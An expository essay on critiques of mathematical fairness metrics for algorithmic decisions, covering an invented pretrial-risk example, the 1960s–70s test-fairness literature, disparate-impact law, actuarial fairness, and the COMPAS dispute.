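# Critiques of Mathematical Fairness Metrics: Technical Definitions, Political Questions and Structural Discrimination

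## What fairness metrics measure and what the dispute is about

Courts, banks, employers and welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide how to treat people. Usually, a statistical model fitted to records of past cases estimates how likely each person is to do something, such as repay a loan or miss a court date. An official or a computer program then acts on this estimate, called a score. A fairness metric is a number that an analyst computes from the resulting decisions, and usually from later outcomes too, and compares across groups such as races or sexes.

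Since about 2012, computer scientists have proposed dozens of conditions that these numbers should meet. Stating an idea such as fairness as a mathematical condition that someone can check or enforce is called formalisation. Critics object that it replaces a political question with a technical one and leaves out the laws, institutions and history that make groups unequal before any algorithm scores them. Defenders answer that even a simple metric reveals hidden assumptions and gives policymakers something to act on. A small invented example is enough to show what the metrics are.

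### One tool and two groups

Suppose a county court uses a tool that predicts which arrested people will miss their next court date. The tool gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and flags everyone above a cut-off as high risk. It has scored 1,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome the tool predicts, is 50% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2.

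| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss court (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged, miss court | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, come to court | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, miss court | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, come to court | 300 | 720 |
| Share of group flagged | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
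| Missed cases (false negative rate) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| Wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Unflagged people who miss court | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

The table assumes that the court released all 2,000 people and recorded who came to court. In practice, developers typically have outcomes only for people whom judges released, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists this gap among the problems that fairness metrics usually do not measure.

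Let G be a person's group and S their score. D = 1 means that the tool flags the person, and Y = 1 means that the person misses court. P(D = 1 | G = 1) is the share flagged among members of Group 1; the vertical bar can be read as "among". *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the field's standard textbook, reduces the many proposed definitions to three families.

**Demographic parity** is the condition that each group receives the decision at the same rate:

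P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2)

The tool fails it, with rates of 50% and 20%. The calculation does not use outcomes, which makes the metric straightforward to audit. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) recommends it to regulators for that reason, but warns that it does not separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. Mitchell and colleagues also mention reasons of principle for leaving outcomes out. The recorded outcome may be less accurate for one group than for another, or the link between group and outcome may be unjust even where the records are right.

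But poor decisions can easily produce this kind of parity. The court could flag another 300 people at random from the 800 unflagged members of Group 2, so that both groups had 500 flags. About 270 of those 300 people would have come to court anyway. Barocas and colleagues give a hiring example in which a company chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, but hires the same proportion of each. The carelessly chosen group then does worse in the job and acquires a poor track record.

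**Error-rate parity** is the condition that the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group. It comes in two halves, one for false positives and one for false negatives:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = 2)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Researchers call the two conditions together "equalised odds". The tool meets the condition on false negatives, since it overlooks 40% of the people who miss court in each group. It fails the condition on false positives, since someone in Group 1 who would have come to court is four times as likely to get a high-risk flag as someone in Group 2 who would have come. This is because Group 1 has more wrong flags (200 against 80) and fewer people who come to court (500 against 800).

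**Calibration** is the condition that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2)

A stricter version adds that the share must equal the score, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 miss court. For a yes/no flag, the corresponding condition is predictive parity, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 2). The tool meets this condition because 60% of flags are correct in both groups. It fails the fuller requirement that unflagged people also have the same chance of missing court in both groups, since that chance is 40% in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2. According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary training often yields roughly calibrated scores without special effort, so a rule demanding calibration may change little in practice.

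Error-rate parity is based on how many of the people who would have come to court were flagged by the tool, while predictive parity is based on how many of the people it flagged came to court. Mitchell and colleagues connect the first with the standpoint of the people being judged and the second with that of the decision-maker, who knows only the score when deciding.

The same eight counts yield other metrics. Overall accuracy differs, at 60% in Group 1 and 84% in Group 2, but the ratio of missed cases to wrong flags is one to one in both. Whether the tool is fair therefore depends on the metric chosen. A dispute of this kind began in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American criminal courts. It led to proofs that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy all the main fairness conditions at once when base rates differ between groups.

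### Prediction problems and policy problems

Estimating who will miss a court date as accurately as possible is a prediction problem, but deciding how to respond to missed dates is a policy problem. It concerns what an institution should do, for whom, with what resources and by what right. A judge might detain a defendant, set bail, or simply release them, and the county might also send reminders, pay for transport, or provide childcare during hearings. Mitchell and colleagues observe that research on fairness metrics has often reduced these options to a choice between release and detention. A metric can then measure how evenly a court distributes detention, but not whether detention was an acceptable response.

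There is good evidence on court-date reminders. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. About half received text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. Judges issued arrest warrants for a missed first date to 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.2% without reminders and 4.8% with them. The messages cost roughly 60 cents per defendant per case. The trial needed no risk score because everyone in the treatment group was assigned to receive the messages.

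Reminders do not solve the policy problem, though. Most of the missed dates remained, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concede that a text message may not help much if someone has no transport or cannot leave work. Earlier trials had mixed results. Two of the five they review found a statistically significant improvement in attendance, and both covered only minor offences. The Santa Clara trial also did not compare reminders with detention. It does show that a court that asks only who will miss a date overlooks at least one cheap and workable option.

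The response to a flag also determines how the errors in the table affect people. If a flag leads to jail, the 200 people in Group 1 whom the tool wrongly flagged are jailed needlessly. If it leads to a free ride to the courthouse, those 200 get a ride they did not need, and the concern is for the 200 people the tool missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly says that a higher false positive rate among Black inmates seems unfair if the result is incarceration, but not if it is a beneficial service. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) goes further and attributes unfairness to the decision about how to use a prediction rather than to the prediction itself.

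Even the prediction problem involves choices that data cannot settle. One is the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. A court might use arrest warrants as its record of missed court dates, but a judge can decline to issue a warrant for someone with a good excuse, such as illness, so the record partly reflects how judges treat excuses. Another choice is how long a defendant's past should count. Mitchell and colleagues report that the makers of one pretrial tool changed it to ignore missed dates after a set period. They made the change in the name of fairness, and it had little to do with accuracy.

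### Two criticisms and a reply

Green and Hu (2018) make two criticisms in their short workshop paper *The Myth in the Methodology*. Later writers have often treated the two as one, but a person can accept either and reject the other.

One criticism is that metrics replace political questions. Green and Hu argue that calling a tool fair because its rates match confuses a mathematical property with a social ideal, which keeps certain questions out of the debate. Metrics of this type compare groups with each other. They do not address what a court owes each defendant regardless of how it treats others, or whether the tool serves a just purpose. The invented tool misses 40% of cases in both groups, and matching rates do not make 40% acceptable. If it also wrongly flagged 40% of the people in each group who would have turned up, it would satisfy equalised odds, but a court that jailed everyone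 it flagged would jail two in five of those people. Even in a country with no history of discrimination, it would be open to dispute whether the state may detain people because of a forecast at all.

The other criticism is about causes. Structural discrimination is disadvantage produced by laws, institutions and accumulated history, not only by one biased decision. Following sociologists, Barocas and colleagues distinguish it from discrimination by organisations (an employer who hires through the social networks of a mostly White staff) and by individuals (a manager who dislikes a certain group). Their American example of structural discrimination is school funding. Much of the money comes from local property taxes, so schools in rich neighbourhoods tend to have more of it, which benefits the children who grow up there.

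The table does not show why members of Group 1 miss court more often. They may live far from the courthouse, with poor bus service, and have jobs without paid leave. Or a hostile clerk may be sending their notices to old addresses. The eight counts would be the same in either case. The table also includes only people who have been arrested, so if the police arrest members of Group 1 for conduct that they overlook in Group 2, its rates will not show this. In Green and Hu's view, even an accurate and calibrated prediction can therefore prolong an injustice. They attribute the higher recorded reoffending of Black Americans to a long history of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded public services, and argue that a court that bases sentences on such predictions punishes people for having lived under those conditions.

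Defenders of metrics accept much of this but dispute what follows from it. They argue that formalisation makes people write down choices they would otherwise make silently: which outcome counts, which groups to compare, which errors matter and how much. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) observes that two metrics built to express the same ideal may lead to opposite conclusions about the same case, because whoever constructs a metric has to add value judgements that the ideal leaves open. Critics see this as evidence that the mathematics hides political choices, while defenders think it exposes them, since people can compare and debate two written formulas in a way they cannot with two officials' hunches.

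Defenders also point to the metrics' practical uses. When an agency publishes error rates by group, people can see which groups its mistakes harm most, and the agency has a reason to collect better data or build a better model. Barocas and colleagues add that if no improvement is possible, that raises doubts about whether the agency should use a model at all. They answer the structural criticism by noting that campaigners can take a claim of discrimination against a named firm or agency to court or to the press, and that body can often provide the remedy, whereas it cannot rebuild a city's transport or schools. Studying one decision rule also does not prevent anyone from studying society. Texas guarantees places at its public universities to pupils who finish in the top tenth of their high-school class. The rule does not mention race, and it promotes racial diversity only because the high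 schools are segregated, so understanding its effects requires studying both the rule and the segregation.

### Diagnostic and constraint

It matters whether an institution uses a fairness metric as a diagnostic or as a constraint. A diagnostic shows that something needs investigation. When the court sees false positive rates of 40% and 10%, it looks for the reason, which may lie in the bus timetable, the address records, the judges' treatment of excuses or the model. If the metric is a constraint, the system must satisfy it. Engineers can impose it by transforming the data before training, building it into the training, or adjusting the cut-offs afterwards, and they can do so without finding out why the gap arose.

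Making the invented tool's false positive rates equal shows the difference. The court could withdraw three-quarters of the flags in Group 1 at random. That would leave 125 flags, 50 of them wrong, and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The tool would then fail to flag 425 of the 500 people in Group 1 who miss court, or 85%, against 40% in Group 2. The court could instead wrongly flag another 240 people in Group 2, which would raise that group's rate to 40% without helping anyone. A finer score would let the court raise the cut-off for Group 1, which is less crude than withdrawing flags at random but would still leave more of the people who miss court unflagged. Whether withdrawing flags is an improvement depends, again, on the policy. It would keep 375 people out of jail if flags lead to jail, but if flags lead to a ride to court, 375 people would lose the ride, including 225 who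 were going to miss their date.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that metrics can help diagnose problems but are unsuitable as targets to optimise. Narayanan, one of the three, has since put this more bluntly. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he calls all fairness metrics "at best diagnostics" and says that no one should ever treat them as constraints.

This dispute reflects a disagreement among philosophers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as whether a metric constitutes fairness or merely suggests it. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. On that view, a calibration gap is itself unfair, so it makes sense to require its removal. Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false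 positives to false negatives only as grounds for suspecting unfairness. The ratio depends on base rates as well as on how much weight the decision-maker gives each kind of error, so a court that weighed the errors the same way for everyone could still produce unequal ratios.

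## Earlier attempts to define fairness in numbers: tests, hiring and insurance, 1964–1990

Between 1966 and 1976, psychologists who studied school and employment tests wrote down most of the fairness conditions that computer scientists now use, because of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in organisations that receive federal money, including universities. Title VII prohibits employers from discriminating on these grounds, or by religion or sex. Employers could keep using professionally developed ability tests as long as they did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Black applicants scored lower on average on many of these tests, so employers, colleges and test publishers needed a way to tell whether a test was discriminating.

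Courts at first gave little guidance on what made a test fair. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) describe the case of Leon Myart, a Black man who took a five-minute screening test when he applied for a job at Motorola. In 1964 a state examiner in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against him because the test took no account of unequal backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court then concluded that Myart had in fact passed, and declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

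### Competing definitions of a fair test

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a large test publisher, gave the first mathematical definition. A college can predict applicants' grades by fitting a straight line (a regression line) to past students' test scores and college grades. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased with respect to a group if these predictions are consistently wrong for its members. If Black students regularly earn better grades than the line predicts from their scores, the test is biased against them. If the predictions are right on average for both groups, the test is unbiased, even if the groups' average scores are far apart. This definition is close to calibration, but it uses an average grade instead of a yes/no outcome.

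Cleary applied the definition to the SAT, a college admission test, at three racially integrated colleges. At two, the regression lines for Black and White students did not differ significantly. At the third, the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition it was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that later, larger studies also found overprediction.

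Such results did not address the objections of people campaigning against tests. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests, arguing that institutions used them to justify denying people economic opportunities. A test could predict grades accurately and still be used in this way. The grades could also be flawed. Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, objected in 1971 that the discussion had assumed the recorded outcome to be "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased", an early version of the target variable problem.

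Thorndike asked whether a test was used fairly, rather than whether the test itself was fair. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, explained that an institution can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly. Under Thorndike's rule, an institution should select from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another could do a job, the groups' selection rates should also be in the ratio 50 to 80. This rule has no common modern counterpart.

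Richard Darlington showed in the same year that these definitions conflict. He restated them as correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the table, G is group, S is test score and Y is outcome, so r(G,S) is the correlation between group and test score. The last two columns give the value of r(G,S) that each definition requires when r(G,Y) is 0.2.

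| Condition for a fair test | Whose idea | Modern counterpart | If r(S,Y) = 0.5 | If r(S,Y) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(G,S) = r(G,Y) ÷ r(S,Y) | Cleary | Calibration | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| r(G,S) = r(G,Y) | Thorndike | None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y) | Darlington | Equalised odds | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| r(G,S) = 0 | Darlington | Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

The match with the modern conditions is exact only if the variables follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The first three rows agree only when the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Otherwise, the less accurately a test predicts the outcome, the more strongly it must be correlated with group membership to satisfy Cleary's definition, and the less strongly to satisfy the equalised-odds version. Darlington recommended abandoning the search for a neutral definition. He proposed that an institution decide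 how much predicted performance it would give up to admit someone from a particular group, express that amount as a number, k, and select accordingly.

### One applicant pool, four answers

Nancy Cole, a psychologist at the American College Testing Program, added another definition in 1973. She argued in *Bias in Selection* that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Computer scientists proposed the same condition in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity". It requires equal false-negative rates across groups, which is one half of error-rate parity. Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year as Cole's paper, though he did not recommend it.

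Cole compared the definitions on invented applicant pools. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A single regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense, but the minority group's average score is one standard deviation lower. About 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed if selected.

| Selection rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
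|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success rates (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington's rule with k = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

With the same test and the same applicants, the minority group gets four or five places under one rule and 20 under another. Cole objected to the first rule because it makes applicants bear the consequences of a weak test. If a test predicts poorly for one group, even that group's high scorers have predictions close to the group's average, and these may all fall below the cut-off. In another of Cole's examples, nobody from the minority group gets a place, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Cole wanted institutions to bear the consequences instead, so that they would have a reason to find better tests.

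In these examples, the share of selected applicants who would succeed fell only modestly compared with a rule that served only the employer, at most from 88% to 81%. One objection to Cole's rule is that minority recruits could acquire a poor track record, as they can under demographic parity. In the pool shown in the table, about 60% of the minority applicants selected by the rule would succeed, compared with about 77% of the majority applicants.

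In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick compared the models by applying them to rejection as well as selection. If it is fair to accept people in proportion to the number who would succeed, it should also be fair to reject them in proportion to the number who would fail. Petersen and Novick showed that Thorndike's rule can satisfy both conditions only if the groups have equal success rates, or if the institution accepts exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

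Cole's pool meets neither condition. Thorndike's rule accepts 43 people for every 100 who would succeed in each group, but for every 100 who would fail, it rejects 125 minority applicants and 157 majority applicants. Judged by rejections, this is unfair to the majority. Even rejecting every minority applicant would not equalize the figures, which would then be 145 for the minority and 150 for the majority.

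Applying Cole's condition both to applicants who would succeed and to those who would fail produces equalised odds. Petersen and Novick described equalised odds but did not support it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not. Petersen and Novick preferred that an institution assign a value to each possible result, such as accepting someone who fails or rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and choose the cut-offs with the highest expected total. The values could reflect the social benefit of reducing disadvantage, but this approach leaves open who should set them. The fundamental problem is then one of policy, which Novick and Petersen described as finding "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged".

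According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on such definitions seems to have stopped almost immediately after that issue. They say this happened because researchers had no agreed way to choose between definitions and because their work had moved away from the practical needs of politics and the law. Many researchers turned to individual test questions. They compared people from different groups who had the same total score and looked for questions that one group answered correctly less often. Test publishers could do this with their own data and remove the questions that stood out. But if every question is unfair to a group to the same degree, the total score is unfair too, and the comparison can't reveal the problem.

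The profession did reach some agreement, though. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) that most testing experts preferred to define bias as consistent over- or underprediction for a group. This was Cleary's definition, which Cole had criticised for serving the selecting institution.

### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

The courts meanwhile took a different approach. Before 1965, the Duke Power Company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring recruits to the other departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests.

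In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees who sued, holding that Title VII covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, 58% of White applicants and 6% of Black applicants had passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. The company had never shown that the diploma or the tests it required were related to the work, and White employees hired without them were doing the same jobs well. The Court also noted that Black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools, and it did not let the company treat the results of that education as neutral.

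Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which grew out of *Griggs*, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. The workers first have to show that a practice excludes their group disproportionately. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm, a step the Supreme Court added in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). In 1989 the Court made the employer's part easier, but Congress largely reversed that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

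The law did not specify how large a difference had to be, but four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), gave a figure in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). A group's rate divided by the highest group's rate is its impact ratio, which New York City later included in its audit law for hiring software.

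On a Connecticut promotion exam, for example, 206 of 259 White candidates (79.5%) and 26 of 48 Black candidates (54.2%) passed. The impact ratio was 54.2 ÷ 79.5 = 68%, well under the threshold. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White candidates, and argued that these final figures defeated the complaint. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that the promotions did nothing for Black candidates whom the exam had already eliminated.

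The four-fifths rule is a form of demographic parity with a margin, which makes it stricter in some ways than the psychologists' definitions. In Cole's pool the impact ratio is 19% under Cleary's rule, 62% under Thorndike's and 78% under Cole's, so all three fall below 80% and would attract the agencies' attention. The agencies explained in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* that the four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. An employer with a ratio below 80% can keep a test that the job requires, and one with a ratio above 80% can still lose a case if the difference is statistically and practically significant. The guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, although the federal government has tried since 2025 to end disparate impact enforcement.

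In 1981 the US Employment Service, a public agency that referred job seekers to employers, also adopted a form of parity as a constraint. It began to rank applicants' test results only against those of their own group (Black, Hispanic or other). A Black applicant who did better than 80% of Black test-takers received the same percentile as a White applicant who did better than 80% of the "other" group. Taking the top fifth on this scale selects a fifth of each group. Hutchinson and Mitchell say the service introduced this practice, known as race-norming, without public debate.

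A committee of the National Research Council defended score adjustments in 1989 on grounds much like Cole's. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and its errors excluded capable minority workers more often than capable White ones. The Department of Justice regarded the adjustments, known as race-norming, as intentional racial discrimination. Congress outlawed them in the 1991 Act but did not settle whether the test was fair without them.

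### Actuarial fairness

Insurers faced a similar attack in the 1970s over risk classification, which means dividing customers into classes and charging each class according to its expected claims. Civil rights campaigners were already fighting redlining, the practice of refusing or overcharging customers in certain neighbourhoods, often Black ones. They and feminist campaigners argued that risk classification was itself discriminatory. According to Ochigame's *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the industry responded by promoting "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk.

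Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and that men cost it $100 a year on average and women $50. Actuarial fairness supports charging men $100 and women $50. A single price of $75 would make women subsidise men. The principle resembles calibration, with prices in place of scores.

But nobody can observe a person's "own" risk. The $100 is an average over men, including careful men who hardly drive. The insurer could classify drivers by mileage instead, and those prices could match average costs just as well, but different people would pay more. So the principle does not determine which classes to use, or whether people should pay for a risk they did not choose, such as living in a neighbourhood with many burglaries.

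Insurers had a practical argument too. If one company charges everyone $75, a rival can win its female customers by offering them $60, leaving the first company with men who cost $100 each to insure. MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* describes how companies used finer classification to attract "good risks" and leave competitors with the bad ones. This is a strong reason for a company not to abandon classification while its rivals keep it. But campaigners wanted a law that would bind every company, and the argument is weaker against such a law, particularly where drivers have to buy insurance.

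Ochigame, drawing on the historian Caley Horan, says that by the early 1980s insurers had defeated federal bills for unisex insurance by presenting pricing as a technical matter beyond the activists' grasp. It is hard to tell how much the concept of actuarial fairness contributed, as opposed to the industry's money and lobbying. The same reasoning failed where Title VII applied. Los Angeles had required women employed by its water and power department to pay about 15% more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted the statistics but found the practice unlawful, since many individual women do not outlive the average man.

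### How far the mathematics helped

After Darlington, the test-fairness debate made it clear that two people who disagreed about a test might agree on every fact about it and differ only in what they wanted from selection. Linn drew the same lesson in 1976 when he wrote that values were "implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Cole's tables showed employers roughly what would be lost under each choice and who would lose it. This literature is evidence against critics' claim that formalisation always hides politics, because the psychologists discussed their value judgements at length.

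None of the definitions settled which value judgement to make, however, and courts and legislatures made the binding decisions. *Griggs* did not need a definition of a fair test because it made the employer responsible for showing that a challenged test was related to the job. Employers usually need a psychologist's study to show this, which gave experts a larger role, but workers could challenge the study before a judge. Insurance customers outside employment had no such procedure. In consumer credit, Ochigame reports, the scoring company Fair, Isaac fended off a proposed ban on its scorecards in the 1970s and helped make statistical scoring the accepted way to prove compliance with anti-discrimination law.

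Campaigners had done better in an earlier dispute, when they refused to treat the insurers' statistics as decisive. From 1881 the life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan charged Black customers more, citing average death rates. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill to forbid this. When opponents produced mortality statistics, Chappelle and his allies replied that those figures described the past, and that the state should legislate for the equality Black Americans could achieve. The bill passed, and five other states adopted similar laws.

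## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that metrics conflict, 2012–2017

Computer scientists took up the problem of defining fairness about 35 years after the psychologists had dropped it. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Capital One was using an online tracking network to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The network estimated each visitor's income, recorded their shopping habits and put them in one of 66 market segments. Steering minorities towards worse credit offers is illegal, but a system like this can do it without any record of race, because location and shopping habits often indicate race.

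### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, used this case as its main example. In machine learning, developers usually choose a model by minimising its loss, a number that represents how bad its mistakes are. Dwork and colleagues proposed making fairness a constraint on this optimisation, so that a company could minimise whatever loss it liked, but only among models that treat similar people similarly.

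The rule requires a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand. Call this distance d(x, y), with 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way and 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The model gives each person a probability of each outcome. For a yes/no decision, the rule is:

|P(yes for x) − P(yes for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two visitors are 0.1 apart, their chances of seeing the better card can differ by at most ten percentage points. The company therefore usually has to leave some decisions partly to chance, since a strict cut-off can give two almost identical people chances of 0 and 1. A solution always exists, because the company can give everybody the same chance. A computer can find the solution with the lowest loss by linear programming, a standard method.

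The rule then depends on the measure d, which Dwork and colleagues wanted to be public and open to debate. They expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and admitted that obtaining such a measure was among the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to compare a small sample of pairs of people, but a sample cannot guarantee that the rule holds for everyone.

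Choosing the distance d is therefore still a political question. Suppose two college applicants are equally able, but one went to a worse school and has lower test scores. Whether they count as similar depends on whether d measures scores or ability. Dwork and colleagues discuss this case as a justification for affirmative action and suggest adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Their method works equally well with either distance, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

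The rule also gives little protection when most of a minority is far from everyone else on the measure. In another of their examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and a lender shows a worse loan offer to nine in ten of its members but only one in ten other people. The similarity rule allows this if the distance between people reflects their credit scores. A hostile lender could then replace the worse offer with an insulting message and drive away most of its minority customers but few others. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues proposed requiring demographic parity and relaxing the similarity rule between the groups while keeping it within each.

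They did not think demographic parity was enough on its own, because an advertiser could satisfy it by showing an ad to the members of one group who want the product and the members of another who do not. They also described their work as "decidedly local", meaning it deals with one institution's decisions and does not guarantee that many such decisions will produce a just society.

### Equal opportunity

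Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, then helped develop a criterion that uses recorded outcomes instead of a measure of similarity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) presented it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with two objections to demographic parity. First, a company can satisfy demographic parity while selecting carelessly in one group, which may happen without bad intent if it has little data on that group. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfectly accurate tool when base rates differ. If 50% of one group and 20% of another will miss court, a tool that flags exactly those people violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues thought such a tool could hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match what actually happens. People who attribute the difference in base rates to injustice have reason to disagree.

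Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds, along with a weaker condition that they called equal opportunity. The weaker condition covers only people who have the favourable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(loan | would repay, G = 1) = P(loan | would repay, G = 2)

Cole proposed this rule for tests in 1973. Hardt and colleagues defended it in much the same way, arguing that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data, since a perfectly accurate tool always satisfies it.

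A developer can meet the condition after training by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. (US employers could not do this by race with a hiring test, because Congress had banned such adjustments in 1991.) Equalised odds may also require a lottery among applicants in a certain score range. Hardt and colleagues compared the options using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

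| Lending rule | What is equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | Chance of default at the cut-off | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | Score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approval rates among people who would not default and among people who would | 80.2% |
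| Demographic parity | Overall approval rate | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equalised odds was expensive because the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the group whose defaults the score predicted worst. The percentages illustrate how the rules compare, but they do not estimate what a real lender would lose. Someone counted as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

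Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method. In one imagined case, a lender's score uses the language people speak at home as a stand-in for race. In another, the score uses income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. The two cases can produce the same statistics on group, score and outcome, so no metric computed from these three can distinguish them. They therefore recommended their criterion as a diagnostic and warned against treating it as proof of fairness, although most of their paper explains how to impose it. Hardt later co-wrote the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, which rejects all such criteria as targets.

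### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a scoring tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison authorities. *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores. ProPublica could still audit the tool, because error rates can be calculated from people's scores, races and later criminal records alone.

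For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records, and found that just under 4% of a sample of 400 were matched wrongly. They counted a person as a reoffender if that person was booked into jail within two years for a new offence other than a traffic ticket or a missed court date. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people.

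COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |
| Wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
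| Missed (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged as higher risk, while White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. After controlling for criminal history, age, sex and later offending, ProPublica also found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

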